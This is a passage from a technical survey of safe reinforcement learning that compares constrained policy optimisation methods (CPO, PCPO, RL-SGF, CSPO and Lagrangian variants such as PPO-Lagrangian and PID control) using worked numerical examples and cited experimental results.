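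The surrogate can underestimate the cost when a new policy changes behavior at more than one step. Suppose a robot enters a corridor with probability 0.1 and, once inside, speeds with probability 0.1. The only cost is 1 for speeding in the corridor, so the expected cost is 0.01. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.5, the expected cost becomes 0.25. To the original 0.01, the surrogate adds 0.4 × 0.1 for entering more often at the old speeding rate and 0.1 × 0.4 for speeding more often at the old entry rate, which gives 0.09. It omits the 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 that comes from both changes together. If both probabilities rise only to 0.12, the surrogate gives 0.014 and the true expected cost is 0.0144.

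CPO therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one with a trust region. Averaged over the visited states, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities may be at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that if the surrogate meets the limit and the policy stays in the trust region, the true metric satisfies

g(θ′) ≤ √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, in absolute value. The bound is very loose. With the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, ε is multiplied by about 5,600. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can't exceed 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.034. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy safe by subtracting an allowance for this error, but its steps would be too small in practice, so CPO gives up that guarantee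 to take larger ones.

For a neural network, even the surrogate problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO replaces it with a simpler one:

minimise ∇L(θ)·Δθ subject to g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δθ ≤ 0 and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ.

The matrix H, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly the policy's action probabilities react to changes in the parameters, so the last condition approximates the KL limit. The solution has the form

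Δθ = −s H⁻¹ (∇L(θ) + λ∇g(θ)),

where s sets the length of the step and λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier of the safety constraint. CPO computes both from scratch at every update. With one constraint there is a closed formula for them, and an iterative method avoids having to invert H.

In the one-parameter example at θ = 0.6, where g = −0.64 and its slope is 1.2, the linear constraint allows a step of up to 0.533. If the trust region isn't binding, CPO proposes θ ≈ 1.133, where g ≈ +0.284. The proposal overshoots because the linear constraint leaves out the upward curve of g. Repeating the step from there gives 1.008 and then 1.00003. This is Newton's method for solving g = 0, which approaches the limit from the unsafe side when the metric curves upwards.

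### Line search, recovery and safety margin

To correct such errors, CPO shortens a proposed step until it passes a check. In the example, one halving gives θ ≈ 0.867, where g ≈ −0.25, provided that the check detects the violation at 1.133. The check evaluates the surrogate on rollouts from the old policy, not the new one, so it catches errors from the linear approximation but not errors in the surrogate. With a cost limit of 0.1, it would accept the robot that enters the corridor and speeds with probability 0.5, because the surrogate gives 0.09. Only the trust region prevents such a large change.

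CPO can therefore end up with an unsafe policy. If no step within the trust region then satisfies the linear constraint, CPO ignores the reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. Suppose H = 1 and δ = 0.005, so a step can be at most 0.1 long. At θ = 1.2, where g = 0.44, the linear constraint requires a step of −0.183, which is too long, so CPO takes the recovery step to θ = 1.1. The required step from there is about −0.095, which the trust region allows. The normal update is therefore possible again and moves θ to about 1.005.

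Achiam and colleagues also build in a margin. They train a small network to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task, and add this probability to the cost. The robot then incurs a cost before it reaches the unsafe area, and a sparse cost becomes smoother. In their tests, the margin almost fully offset CPO's approximation errors, but it is a heuristic, and no theorem determines how large it should be.

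The quality of the gradient estimates also matters, because overestimating the cost gradient can make too small a correction look sufficient. CPO estimates advantages with learned value functions, and a setting controls how much weight these estimates give to costs far in the future. Achiam and colleagues found that without enough discounting, the estimates greatly exaggerated the size of the cost gradient, and CPO took unsafe steps.

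CPO estimates the value of g, both gradients and H from a single batch of rollouts. For a simulated four-legged robot and a network with several thousand parameters, each update used 100,000 time steps, or about 200 rollouts of 500 steps.

### Stepping first and projecting afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, the projection method suggested earlier as a comparison for SCPO. PCPO first takes a reward step within the trust region, then projects the result onto the linearised cost limit. Both stages have closed-form solutions, and PCPO uses neither a line search nor a separate recovery step.

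Recovery is faster this way because the trust region limits only the reward step. In the recovery example above, PCPO first moves from θ = 1.2 to 1.3 and then projects to about 1.017. It gets almost as far in one update as CPO does in two, but its total step of −0.183 is well over the trust region's limit of 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove the same worst-case bound as for CPO when the starting policy is safe. If it is unsafe, the bound accounts for the larger step by adding to δ a term proportional to the square of the violation, which roughly doubles the bound in this example.

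The projection stage can define "nearest" in two ways. The Euclidean version measures distance between parameters, and the KL version uses H to measure distance between the policies' action probabilities. Suppose H = diag(9, 1), so behaviour is much more sensitive to the first parameter, and ∇g = (1, 1), so the cost rises equally with both. If the reward step exceeds the linear limit by 0.2, the Euclidean projection lowers both parameters by 0.1, while the KL projection lowers the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.18. Both remove the excess, but the KL projection changes behaviour less, with an approximate divergence of 0.018 compared with 0.05 for the Euclidean projection.

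The choice of projection also affects where training stops. Suppose the policy is on the boundary and the loss gradient is (−9, −1). The reward step, which accounts for H, points in the direction (1, 1), straight out of the safe region. The Euclidean projection returns the policy to where it started, so training stalls. But moving along the boundary in the direction (1, −1) would lower the loss, to first order, by 8 for each unit added to the first parameter. The KL projection finds this direction, turning a reward step of (1, 1) into (0.8, −0.8). Yang and colleagues show that the two versions generally converge to different points. A constrained optimum requires ∇L and ∇g to point in opposite directions, but the Euclidean version can stop where H⁻¹∇L, rather than ∇L, points opposite to ∇g.

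The problem arises when the raw update and the projection use different measures of distance. SCPO avoids it because its raw update is a plain gradient step and its projection is Euclidean. Replacing the gradient step with an update from an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, could bring the problem back, and the proof that SCPO's steps lower the loss would no longer apply.

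### Replacing the linear limit with a ball

CPO and PCPO ignore the curvature of g and rely on small steps. RL-SGF, which Mestres and colleagues proposed in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, includes an allowance for curvature in the constraint. In each round it runs N episodes of the current policy, estimates g and both gradients, and solves

minimise ∇L(θ)·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h)
subject to αh g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δθ + ‖Δθ‖²/(2h) ≤ 0.

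The step size h and the parameter α are positive numbers chosen in advance. This is a QCQP over the full parameter space, and it is a projection like SCPO's. Completing the squares shows that RL-SGF moves to the point nearest to the raw update −h∇L(θ) in a ball with centre −h∇g(θ) and radius h√A, where

A = ‖∇g(θ)‖² − 2αg(θ).

If the raw update is already inside the ball, RL-SGF uses it unchanged. Otherwise the solution is

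Δθ = −h/(1 + u) · (∇L(θ) + u∇g(θ)), with u = ‖∇g(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖/√A − 1.

With a single constraint, RL-SGF therefore doesn't need a solver, and the extra work per update is little more than a few inner products.

If the true gradient were available, SCPO's ball would have almost the same form as RL-SGF's. RL-SGF uses 1/h where SCPO uses the smoothness constant ℓ. RL-SGF also multiplies the safety margin by αh, which must be less than 1, so each update can use only part of the margin. Mestres and colleagues point out that RL-SGF's update is a special case of the moving balls algorithm (2010), a constrained optimization method that fits a new ball around each iterate.

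In the one-parameter example with h = 0.4 and α = 1, the raw update is again 0.6, and the constraint becomes −0.256 + 1.2Δθ + 1.25Δθ² ≤ 0. The largest allowed step is 0.180, so the policy moves to θ ≈ 0.780, where g ≈ −0.39. The next three rounds move θ to about 0.873, 0.926 and 0.956. Each round uses slightly less than 40% of the remaining margin. With h close to 0.5 and α close to 2, the first step would have gone almost all the way to θ = 1, but it would have left no margin for errors in the estimates.

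The number u acts as a Lagrange multiplier. It is 0.64 in the first round and approaches 0.75, the correct multiplier for this problem, as θ approaches 1. The Lagrangian methods in the next section store a multiplier and adjust it gradually, whereas RL-SGF computes a new one at every update.

The two-parameter example shows the differences between the methods more clearly. The policy is at (1, 0), on the boundary of the disc, and the raw update is (0.1, 0.3). For CPO and PCPO, let H be the identity matrix and the trust region as large as the length of the raw update, 0.316. With exact gradients, the methods then give these results, with SCPO's earlier result for comparison:

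| Method | New policy | g | Share of the raw update's predicted loss reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, before any line search | (1, 0.316) | +0.100 | 95% |
| PCPO | (1, 0.3) | +0.090 | 90% |
| RL-SGF, h = 0.4, α = 1 | (0.959, 0.253) | −0.016 | 72% |
| SCPO, with one cached inward update | (0.906, 0.149) | −0.157 | 35% |

CPO and PCPO step along the tangent of the disc, which takes them outside it. RL-SGF turns the step inwards just enough to stay safe. It needs no cached update to find the inward direction, because the gradient provides it.

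### Staying safe with noisy estimates

With exact values and gradients, every RL-SGF policy is safe if the first one is and h is below both 1/α and 1/ℓ. The true values are unknown, however, and the purpose of the unused margin is to absorb the errors in the estimates. By the smoothness assumption, the next policy is safe if neither the value of g nor its gradient is off by more than

M = [ (1 − αh)|g(θ)| + ½(1/h − ℓ)‖Δθ‖² ] / (1 + ‖Δθ‖),

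where g(θ) is the estimated value, which must not be positive. In the first round of the one-parameter example, M is about 0.33. The estimate of g could be wrong by 0.33 and the slope by another 0.33, and the policy at θ ≈ 0.780 would still be safe.

Mestres and colleagues then calculate how many episodes make each error smaller than M with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for a failure probability. Both errors are smaller than M with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so the next policy is safe with at least that probability. For q constraints and H updates in a row, the failure probabilities add up, and all the policies are safe with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ. With one constraint and 1,000 updates, an overall confidence of 99% requires δ = 0.000005. The required number of episodes depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ, so even a δ this small adds relatively few episodes.

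The required number also grows as 1/M², which has a larger effect. After four rounds of the example, at θ ≈ 0.956, M has fallen to about 0.05, so the same confidence takes about 43 times as many episodes as at the start. If the best policy is on the boundary, the margin, the steps and M all shrink to zero as training approaches it, so the guarantee is hardest to keep for the policies most likely to be deployed.

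M depends on the estimates, so one can check whether N was large enough only after running the episodes. Mestres and colleagues recommend adding episodes until the condition holds. But each additional check is another chance for an unlucky set of episodes to pass, and the guarantee's probability of 1 − 2δ doesn't account for repeated checks. Dividing δ among a fixed maximum number of checks would solve this.

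The theory also needs a value for ℓ. A stochastic policy makes it possible to bound ℓ without a model of the environment. A small change in θ can change the probability of each action only by a limited factor, which also limits the change in the probability of a whole rollout, whatever the physics. Given limits on the per-step cost and on the derivatives of the log-probabilities, Mestres and colleagues can therefore calculate a smoothness constant. (Their first paper describes this constant as a limit on the slope of g, but the argument needs a limit on how fast the slope changes, which is how their second paper defines it.)

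Such a bound must hold for every possible environment, so it may be far above the true constant and force very small steps. It is also easier to obtain for the policies used in the navigation experiments than for large neural networks. Those policies computed the average action as a weighted sum of 400 or 4,000 fixed bump-shaped functions of the state, then added truncated Gaussian noise. One of these experiments used h = 0.5, which the theory permits only if ℓ is below 2.

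### Recovering from an unsafe policy

If the current policy is unsafe, RL-SGF can use the same formula as long as the ball exists, which requires ‖∇g(θ)‖² to be at least 2αg(θ). At θ = 1.2, the one-parameter example gives a step of −0.076, which lowers g from 0.44 to about 0.26. Each further round removes roughly 40% of the remaining violation. This update still takes the loss into account, unlike CPO's recovery step. Recovery is gradual because the update makes the smallest correction that the constraint allows.

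Mestres and colleagues also give a condition under which a single update makes an unsafe policy safe again, with the same probability of 1 − 2δ. Roughly, the violation must be small and the step long. In the two-parameter example, one update from (1.01, 0) reduces g from about 0.020 to about −0.004. In the one-parameter example, the condition never holds just outside the boundary, because the only correction is a tiny step straight back. The policy then becomes safe only in the limit, unless g includes a safety margin.

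### Using old episodes again

RL-SGF discards its episodes after each update. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, Mestres and colleagues extend it to a method called RSGF-RL, which can also learn from episodes of earlier policies. To correct for the difference between the policies, it multiplies the score of an old episode by an importance weight,

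w = π(a₀ | s₀; θ)/π(a₀ | s₀; θ_old) · π(a₁ | s₁; θ)/π(a₁ | s₁; θ_old) · …

An episode that the new policy would produce twice as often as the old one counts double. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of this weight, as in the likelihood-ratio formula, and the estimates remain unbiased.

These weights can vary widely because each is a product over all the steps in an episode. If the new policy gives each action in a 50-step episode a 1% higher probability than the old one, the weight is about 1.6. If the probabilities are 5% higher, the weight is about 11, and a few such episodes can dominate the average. Mestres and colleagues give a bound on the variance that grows exponentially with the distance between the old and new parameters and with the episode length. So only episodes from recent policies are much use.

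In the navigation experiment, RSGF-RL used only episodes from the current policy and the one before it. Even with this limit, reusing the previous policy's episodes made little difference to learning speed. Learning became clearly faster when Mestres and colleagues clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2, but clipping biases the estimates, so the safety theorem does not cover the faster variant.

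RSGF-RL also adds a parameter β that scales the curvature term in the constraint independently of the step size. The term becomes β‖Δθ‖²/(2h), and h must be below β/ℓ instead of 1/ℓ. A larger β shrinks the ball and leaves more room for errors. The method can handle several constraints, but it then needs a solver. It also adds a constraint that keeps the parameters bounded.

To prove convergence, Mestres and colleagues treat RSGF-RL as a noisy version of a continuous flow that never leaves the safe region. Under some regularity conditions, RSGF-RL converges with probability one to the set of KKT points, where no small safe step lowers the loss to first order. This also requires that the steps shrink at a suitable rate and that the errors in the updates vanish, which generally means the number of episodes per update has to keep growing. As with SCPO, the final policy may not be the best safe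 one. The guarantee is still stronger than SCPO's in one respect, because if SCPO's bank lacks the right direction, SCPO can also stall where a small safe step would help.

### Changing the trust region or the correction

C-TRPO (2024) changes the trust region by adding a term to the KL divergence that grows to infinity as a policy approaches the cost limit, so a trust region around a safe policy contains only safe policies. The term resembles the logarithmic barrier in LB-SGD, but it doesn't shift the optimum inwards because it is part of the distance measure instead of the loss. It depends on the cost of a policy that has not yet run, so in practice C-TRPO has to estimate it from the current policy's rollouts, much as CPO does.

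*CSPO* (2026) concentrates on the return to safety. It starts from a Lagrangian method, which adds λg(θ) to the loss, and strengthens the multiplier whenever the policy is unsafe:

λ_eff = λ + αg(θ)/‖∇g(θ)‖².

The added term comes from the shortest step that would bring the linearised metric back to zero, which has length g(θ)/‖∇g(θ)‖. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this step to aim for. The correction is smaller where g is steeper, because a shorter step is enough. It doesn't depend on the units of the cost, because doubling g also doubles its gradient. It vanishes when the policy is safe, so the modified problem has the same KKT points as the original.

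The correction may still be too weak to help immediately. At θ = 1.2 in the one-parameter example, the shortest step back has length 0.183. Even with α = 1, the new term adds only 0.183 to the gradient, while the loss contributes −1.5. If λ starts at zero, training keeps moving away from the safe region until λ reaches about 0.55. CSPO can shorten this delay but does not eliminate it. It also does nothing to prevent the violation, since the correction begins only after g becomes positive.

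*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces both the cost and the way of combining the gradients. The new cost measures future risk from a given state. In its simplest form, the risk is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, or zero if no violation ever occurs. With γ = 0.99, a violation in 10 steps gives a risk of 0.90 and one in 100 steps gives 0.37. The full version also reflects how serious a violation is. A neural network can learn this function from rollouts in the same way as an ordinary value function.

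The update starts with two directions, one that improves the task reward and one that lowers the risk. If they conflict (the angle between them is more than 90 degrees), the method removes from each the part that opposes the other. It then scales the resulting directions to the same length and adds them. At (1, 0) in the two-parameter example, using g as the risk, the task direction (0.1, 0.3) becomes (0, 0.3) and the risk direction (−2, 0) becomes (−1.8, 0.6). The combined direction is about (−0.58, 0.81), and a step of length 0.1 along it gives a policy with g ≈ −0.11.

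Hao and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and a small enough step size, every such update improves the task reward and lowers the risk. They also show that the policy reaches a low-risk region within a limited number of updates and stays there. However, the method has no safety budget, so it can't accept more risk in exchange for reward. In the one-parameter example, the two directions are exactly opposite, so if g were the risk, the update would be zero and training would stop at θ = 0.6. Hao and colleagues' risk measure largely avoids this because it is zero as long as no violation occurs, but for the same reason it doesn't show when a safe policy is close to the boundary.

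### How these methods differ from SCPO

SCPO needs less information, so it also works with deterministic controllers and worst-case metrics. But when rollouts do provide the gradient, it is worth using. In the two-parameter example, RL-SGF reduced the loss about twice as much as SCPO did and didn't need to run an unsafe raw update first.

SCPO has the advantage of measuring a candidate policy before accepting it. CPO, PCPO and RL-SGF accept the new policy unmeasured, so a violation shows up only in the next batch of rollouts. One could add SCPO's check to any of them, since the next round has to run the new policy anyway. If those rollouts showed a violation, training could return to the previous policy and take a shorter step, although the unsafe policy would still have run once. With noisy scores, the check would also need a confidence margin like the one in RL-SGF.

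The methods also measure the size of a step differently. SCPO and RL-SGF use distances between parameters, so their steps depend on the parameters' units. CPO's trust region avoids this by using the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the old and new policies. SCPO couldn't adopt this directly because its policies are deterministic, and the KL divergence between two deterministic policies is infinite when they choose different actions in a state, no matter how similar the actions are.

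## How do Lagrangian methods handle the same constraint?

CPO and RL-SGF compute a new Lagrange multiplier at every update and then discard it. Lagrangian methods keep one multiplier throughout training and adjust it after each batch of rollouts, raising it while the policy is unsafe and lowering it while the policy is safe. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm can work on, but individual policies can still break the limit.

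### Putting a price on the constraint

The Lagrangian adds the safety metric to the loss:

L(θ) + λg(θ), with λ ≥ 0.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty weight on constraint violation. For a fixed θ with g(θ) ≤ 0, the largest value of this expression over λ ≥ 0 is L(θ), reached at λ = 0. If g(θ) > 0, the expression grows without limit as λ increases. Minimising this largest value over θ is therefore the same as minimising L over the safe policies.

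Lagrangian methods swap the order of the minimisation and maximisation. They minimise the Lagrangian over θ for each λ, then choose the λ that makes this minimum as large as possible. In the one-parameter example, the Lagrangian is −1.5θ + λ(θ² − 1). For a given positive λ, its minimum is −0.5625/λ − λ, at θ = 0.75/λ. The largest such minimum is −1.5, at λ = 0.75, which gives θ = 1. This is the best safe policy, so the swap does not change the solution in this example.

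If we knew the correct multiplier λ in advance, we could keep it fixed, but small errors matter. With λ = 0.7, the minimum moves to θ ≈ 1.07, where g ≈ +0.15. With λ = 0.8, it moves to θ ≈ 0.94, which is safe but leaves some of the margin unused. The correct λ also depends on units. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes it ten times as large, although the best policy stays the same.

### What each update needs to know

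Minimising the Lagrangian completely for every λ would take a full training run each time. In practice, these methods alternate single steps:

θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + λ∇g(θ))
λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g(θ))

Here η_λ is the dual step size. The second update uses g(θ) because, when θ minimises the Lagrangian, g(θ) is the slope of that minimum with respect to λ.

The multiplier update needs only the measured value of g, so it works with a black-box constraint, but the policy update needs the gradient of g. For a stochastic policy, the likelihood-ratio formula provides this gradient, usually with the help of a cost critic, a network trained on rollouts to predict future cost. Alternatively, one can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and train on the result as an ordinary reward. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020)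 preferred separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly, and each change would leave a single critic trained on the mixture out of date.

A cost critic can even supply a gradient for a deterministic policy. *SGPC* (2026) describes a version for algorithms that learn from stored data, where the critic predicts the cost that follows an action in a given state. Training differentiates this prediction with respect to the action, and the action with respect to θ. The deterministic controllers in SCPO's experiments therefore wouldn't rule out a Lagrangian method. But the critic has to predict a cost that is summed over the steps of a rollout, which a worst-case metric is not, and an inaccurate critic gives a wrong gradient.

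### PPO-Lagrangian

The best-known implementation builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits each update by clipping. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability during the rollouts. Once this ratio has moved more than, say, 20% from 1 in the direction that improves the objective, the action no longer contributes to the gradient.

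OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to a widely used software library, adds two things to PPO: a penalty in the objective and an update for λ. Each round begins with a batch of rollouts, often 20,000 steps. Their average cost J changes the multiplier by η_λ(J − d), where d is the cost limit. Two critics then estimate the reward advantage A and the cost advantage A_c of each recorded action. PPO trains on the combination

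(A − λA_c) / (1 + λ).

An action with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1 scores (2 − 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5 at λ = 1, so PPO makes it more likely. At λ = 3 it scores (2 − 3)/(1 + 3) = −0.25, so PPO makes it less likely. Stooke and colleagues introduced the division by 1 + λ because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large policy updates.

*CSPO* tested PPO-Lagrangian with a starting multiplier λ of 0.001, a dual step size of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25. With these settings, the plain update rule would raise λ by 0.35 in one round if the average cost were 35. OmniSafe lets users choose a different optimiser for λ, which changes the size of these steps.

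### Delay and overshoot

In the one-parameter example, let λ start at 0 and set the dual step size to 1. The policy step size is 0.4, as before, and each round updates θ first. The first six rounds go as follows:

| Round | λ in the policy step | New θ | g(θ) | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.200 | +0.440 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.440 | 1.378 | +0.898 | 1.338 |
| 3 | 1.338 | 0.503 | −0.747 | 0.591 |
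| 4 | 0.591 | 0.865 | −0.251 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.340 | 1.230 | +0.513 | 0.853 |
| 6 | 0.853 | 0.991 | −0.018 | 0.835 |

The multiplier λ starts at zero, so the first step is the raw update. The policy is already unsafe in round 2, but θ keeps rising because the penalty gradient is still smaller than the loss gradient. By the time the penalty is large enough to reverse this, λ is almost twice its correct value of 0.75, and θ falls to 0.503, further from the boundary than where it started. The multiplier then drops too far, and the policy violates the constraint again in round 5. The swings get smaller, and from round 10 onwards θ stays within 0.02 of 1.

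A smaller dual step makes the swings gentler but the first violation much worse. With a dual step size of 0.1, the first six policies are all unsafe, and the third reaches θ ≈ 2.0, where g ≈ 3.0. This happens because λ starts at zero and can never exceed the dual step size times the sum of the violations so far. Reaching λ = 0.75 with a step size of 0.1 therefore takes violations that add up to at least 7.5. Any Lagrangian method that starts with λ = 0 has to violate an active constraint before λ can rise to the value that enforces it.

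The order of the updates also affects convergence. In the table, every policy step uses a multiplier that already reflects the latest rollouts. *CSPO*'s pseudocode updates λ after the policy, from rollouts of the old policy, so each measurement affects training one round later. (The multiplier update also comes last in OmniSafe's text, but first in its list of function calls.) In the example, this extra delay lowers the maximum dual step size for convergence from 1.75 to 0.375, so the iterates would diverge with a step size of 1.

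*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the best multiplier λ jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit. Choosing the best λ outright in each round, instead of adjusting it gradually, would therefore give the policy either no penalty or the largest one allowed.

### What the theory guarantees

Swapping the order of minimisation and maximisation can change the answer. Suppose only two policies are available. Policy A has a loss of 0 and g = −1, while policy B has a loss of −3 and g = +1. Only A is safe, so the lowest safe loss is 0. The Lagrangians of A and B are −λ and −3 + λ, and the smaller of the two is largest at λ = 1.5, where both equal −1.5. The difference of 1.5 between this value and the lowest safe loss is called the duality gap.

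The gap closes if a policy may randomise. Choosing A or B with equal probability at the start of each rollout gives an expected loss of −1.5 and an expected g of exactly 0. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, according to *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). The result covers the set of all stochastic policies and requires at least one that meets the limits with some margin. For finite CMDPs, the gap is zero because reward and cost are both linear in the state-action frequencies, which makes the problem a linear program. A neural network of fixed size can't represent every stochastic policy, so some gap may remain in practice.

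A zero gap means that the right λ exists, but an algorithm still has to find it. According to Mestres and colleagues, the convergence proof by Paternain and colleagues assumes that each round fully solves an unconstrained reinforcement-learning problem, which is intractable. Other proofs allow partial policy updates but require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that with a slow multiplier, many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect, as the example with a dual step size of 0.1 also shows.

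In 2020, Ding and colleagues proved a convergence rate for a method that alternates multiplier updates with natural policy gradient steps, which rescale the gradient by the inverse Fisher matrix as CPO does. For finite CMDPs with a table of policy parameters and exact gradients, the reward shortfall and constraint violation, each averaged over all T policies, shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The multiplier update alone is enough to keep the average value of g at or below λ/(η_λT), where λ is the latest multiplier. This bound is 0.853/5 ≈ 0.17 after five rounds of the example, and it approaches zero as T grows if λ stays bounded.

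An average guarantee can hold even if training never settles. The method could alternate between policies A and B forever, since it picks B when λ is slightly below 1.5 and A when λ is slightly above. The average of g would be zero, but half of the policies would have g = +1, possibly including the last one. Using the guarantee would require storing all the policies and picking one at random for each rollout. Averaging the network weights instead doesn't work in general, because the averaged network can behave unlike any of the originals.

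A guarantee for the last policy usually requires changing the Lagrangian. Ding and colleagues later added regularisation terms that damp the cycling, and *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a quadratic term to make the multiplier change smoothly with the cost. These terms also shift the solution slightly away from the constrained optimum. The convergence proof in *Structural Dual Adaptation* again covers tabular policies, so none of these results guarantees that the final policy of an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian run is safe.

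### Controlling the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the oscillation as a control problem, in which λ is the input and the cost is the quantity to hold at its limit. The standard update only adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Their method adds two terms from the PID controllers common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D ∂).

I is the running total of g, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. The proportional term responds immediately to the current violation and relaxes as soon as the violation ends. The derivative term raises the multiplier when the cost is rising, even if the policy is still safe.

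In the one-parameter example with K_I = 1, each round of the standard update shrinks small errors near the solution to about 63% of their size on average. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.2 lowers this to about 28%, but the solution becomes unstable if K_P exceeds 0.375. PID control also can't remove the initial violations incurred while learning the multiplier. Once the policy settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the whole multiplier must come from the running total of past violations.

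Stooke and colleagues tested their method in Safety Gym, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. The standard update produced oscillations or overshoot in most environments. A larger K_I reduced them but also reduced the reward, because noisy cost estimates made λ swing between extremes. Proportional control damped the oscillations at moderate values of K_I while keeping the reward high, and derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in an example with the four-legged robot. Stooke and colleagues also proposed rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. With this change, learning was nearly identical when they multiplied all rewards by 0.1 or by 10.

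Later evidence is less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and the standard update, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with the standard update and 19.9 with no constraint.

Spoor and colleagues ran the most systematic study of the multiplier λ. The 2026 revision covers 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each, across eight tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. For every task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per value. They then compared the best fixed value with the standard update and PID control at two cost limits. The best fixed λ varied with both the task and the limit, and even a carefully chosen value could leave the average cost far below the limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 25,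 the average cost was only 4.75.

Learning λ can also work better than fixing it. In the first version of the study, the standard update matched the best fixed value on two of four tasks and outperformed it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the different path training takes when λ changes. In the revision, no method consistently performed best, and results varied so much between seeds that a method could be safe on average while some of its runs broke the limit. The researchers tested PID control with only one setting and without the derivative term, so the results don't show how well a tuned controller would perform.

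*CSPO*'s measurements suggest that a method that recovers faster doesn't always have fewer violations. Over nine tasks with five seeds each, PID control returned to safety faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it took 9 epochs on average, compared with 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. But PID control also had more violations on seven of the nine tasks. Both methods were baselines for *CSPO*'s own algorithm, so they may not have been tuned as well as possible. In a separate test of four starting multipliers, a high multiplier often made PPO-Lagrangian too cautious, and a low one could lead to long violations or oscillating costs.

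The augmented Lagrangian, an older remedy, adds a quadratic penalty to the objective. The policy step then uses λ + ρg(θ) instead of λ wherever this sum is positive, where ρ is the strength of the penalty. This resembles proportional control and takes effect before the policy becomes unsafe. In the one-parameter example with λ = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the penalty starts at θ ≈ 0.71. However, ρ usually also sets the dual step size, so a stronger penalty makes λ change faster.

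Recent work has extended both ideas. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances, with the standard and PID updates as special cases, but tests it only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles constraints that apply separately in each state, so a neural network has to learn a λ for each one. This makes oscillation worse, because the network may penalise safe states near a hazard or lose the penalties for hazards that the policy no longer visits. The paper again uses a quadratic penalty to counter this.

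### Tighter limits and switching

A simpler precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the one-parameter example trains with θ² ≤ 0.81 instead of θ² ≤ 1, and a dual step size of 1, θ goes to 1.2, 1.195, 0.602, 0.816 and 0.987, and eventually settles at 0.9. Only the first two policies break the real limit, but the final loss is worse, at −1.35 instead of −1.5. Spoor and colleagues raise this option because results differ widely between seeds. The right margin depends on how far a particular task overshoots, which is hard to know before training.

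CRPO (2021) uses no multiplier. It measures the cost in each round, and if the cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, it takes a step that improves the reward and ignores the cost. Otherwise it takes a step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1 and no tolerance, θ goes from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.9, 1.05, 0.84, 0.99, 1.14 and 0.912. CRPO reacts in the round after a violation because no multiplier has to grow first, and no leftover multiplier holds the policy back once the violation ends.

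CRPO still crosses the constraint boundary repeatedly, because it makes a correction only after a measured violation. With a fixed step size, it never settles either. For finite CMDPs, it converges at a rate of order 1/√T, like the method by Ding and colleagues. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the rounds in which the measured cost was acceptable. Excluding the other rounds avoids the problem with policies A and B, where the average cost could be acceptable even though one of the two policies was unsafe.

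### Why the method remains popular

Unlike SCPO and the safe black-box methods, Lagrangian methods can start from an unsafe policy, such as a network with random weights. The Lagrange multiplier raises the penalty on the safety cost until reducing that cost becomes worthwhile. The same mechanism handles later violations, for instance when the policy discovers a faster but riskier way to do a task, whereas CPO needs a separate recovery step.

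Lagrangian methods also need little extra computation. Apart from the cost critic, they add one line of arithmetic per round, with no QCQP, Fisher matrix or line search. Computation grows with network size just as it does in unconstrained training. OmniSafe provides Lagrangian versions of six standard algorithms, including some that learn from stored data, and Safe RLHF uses the same scheme to train language models.

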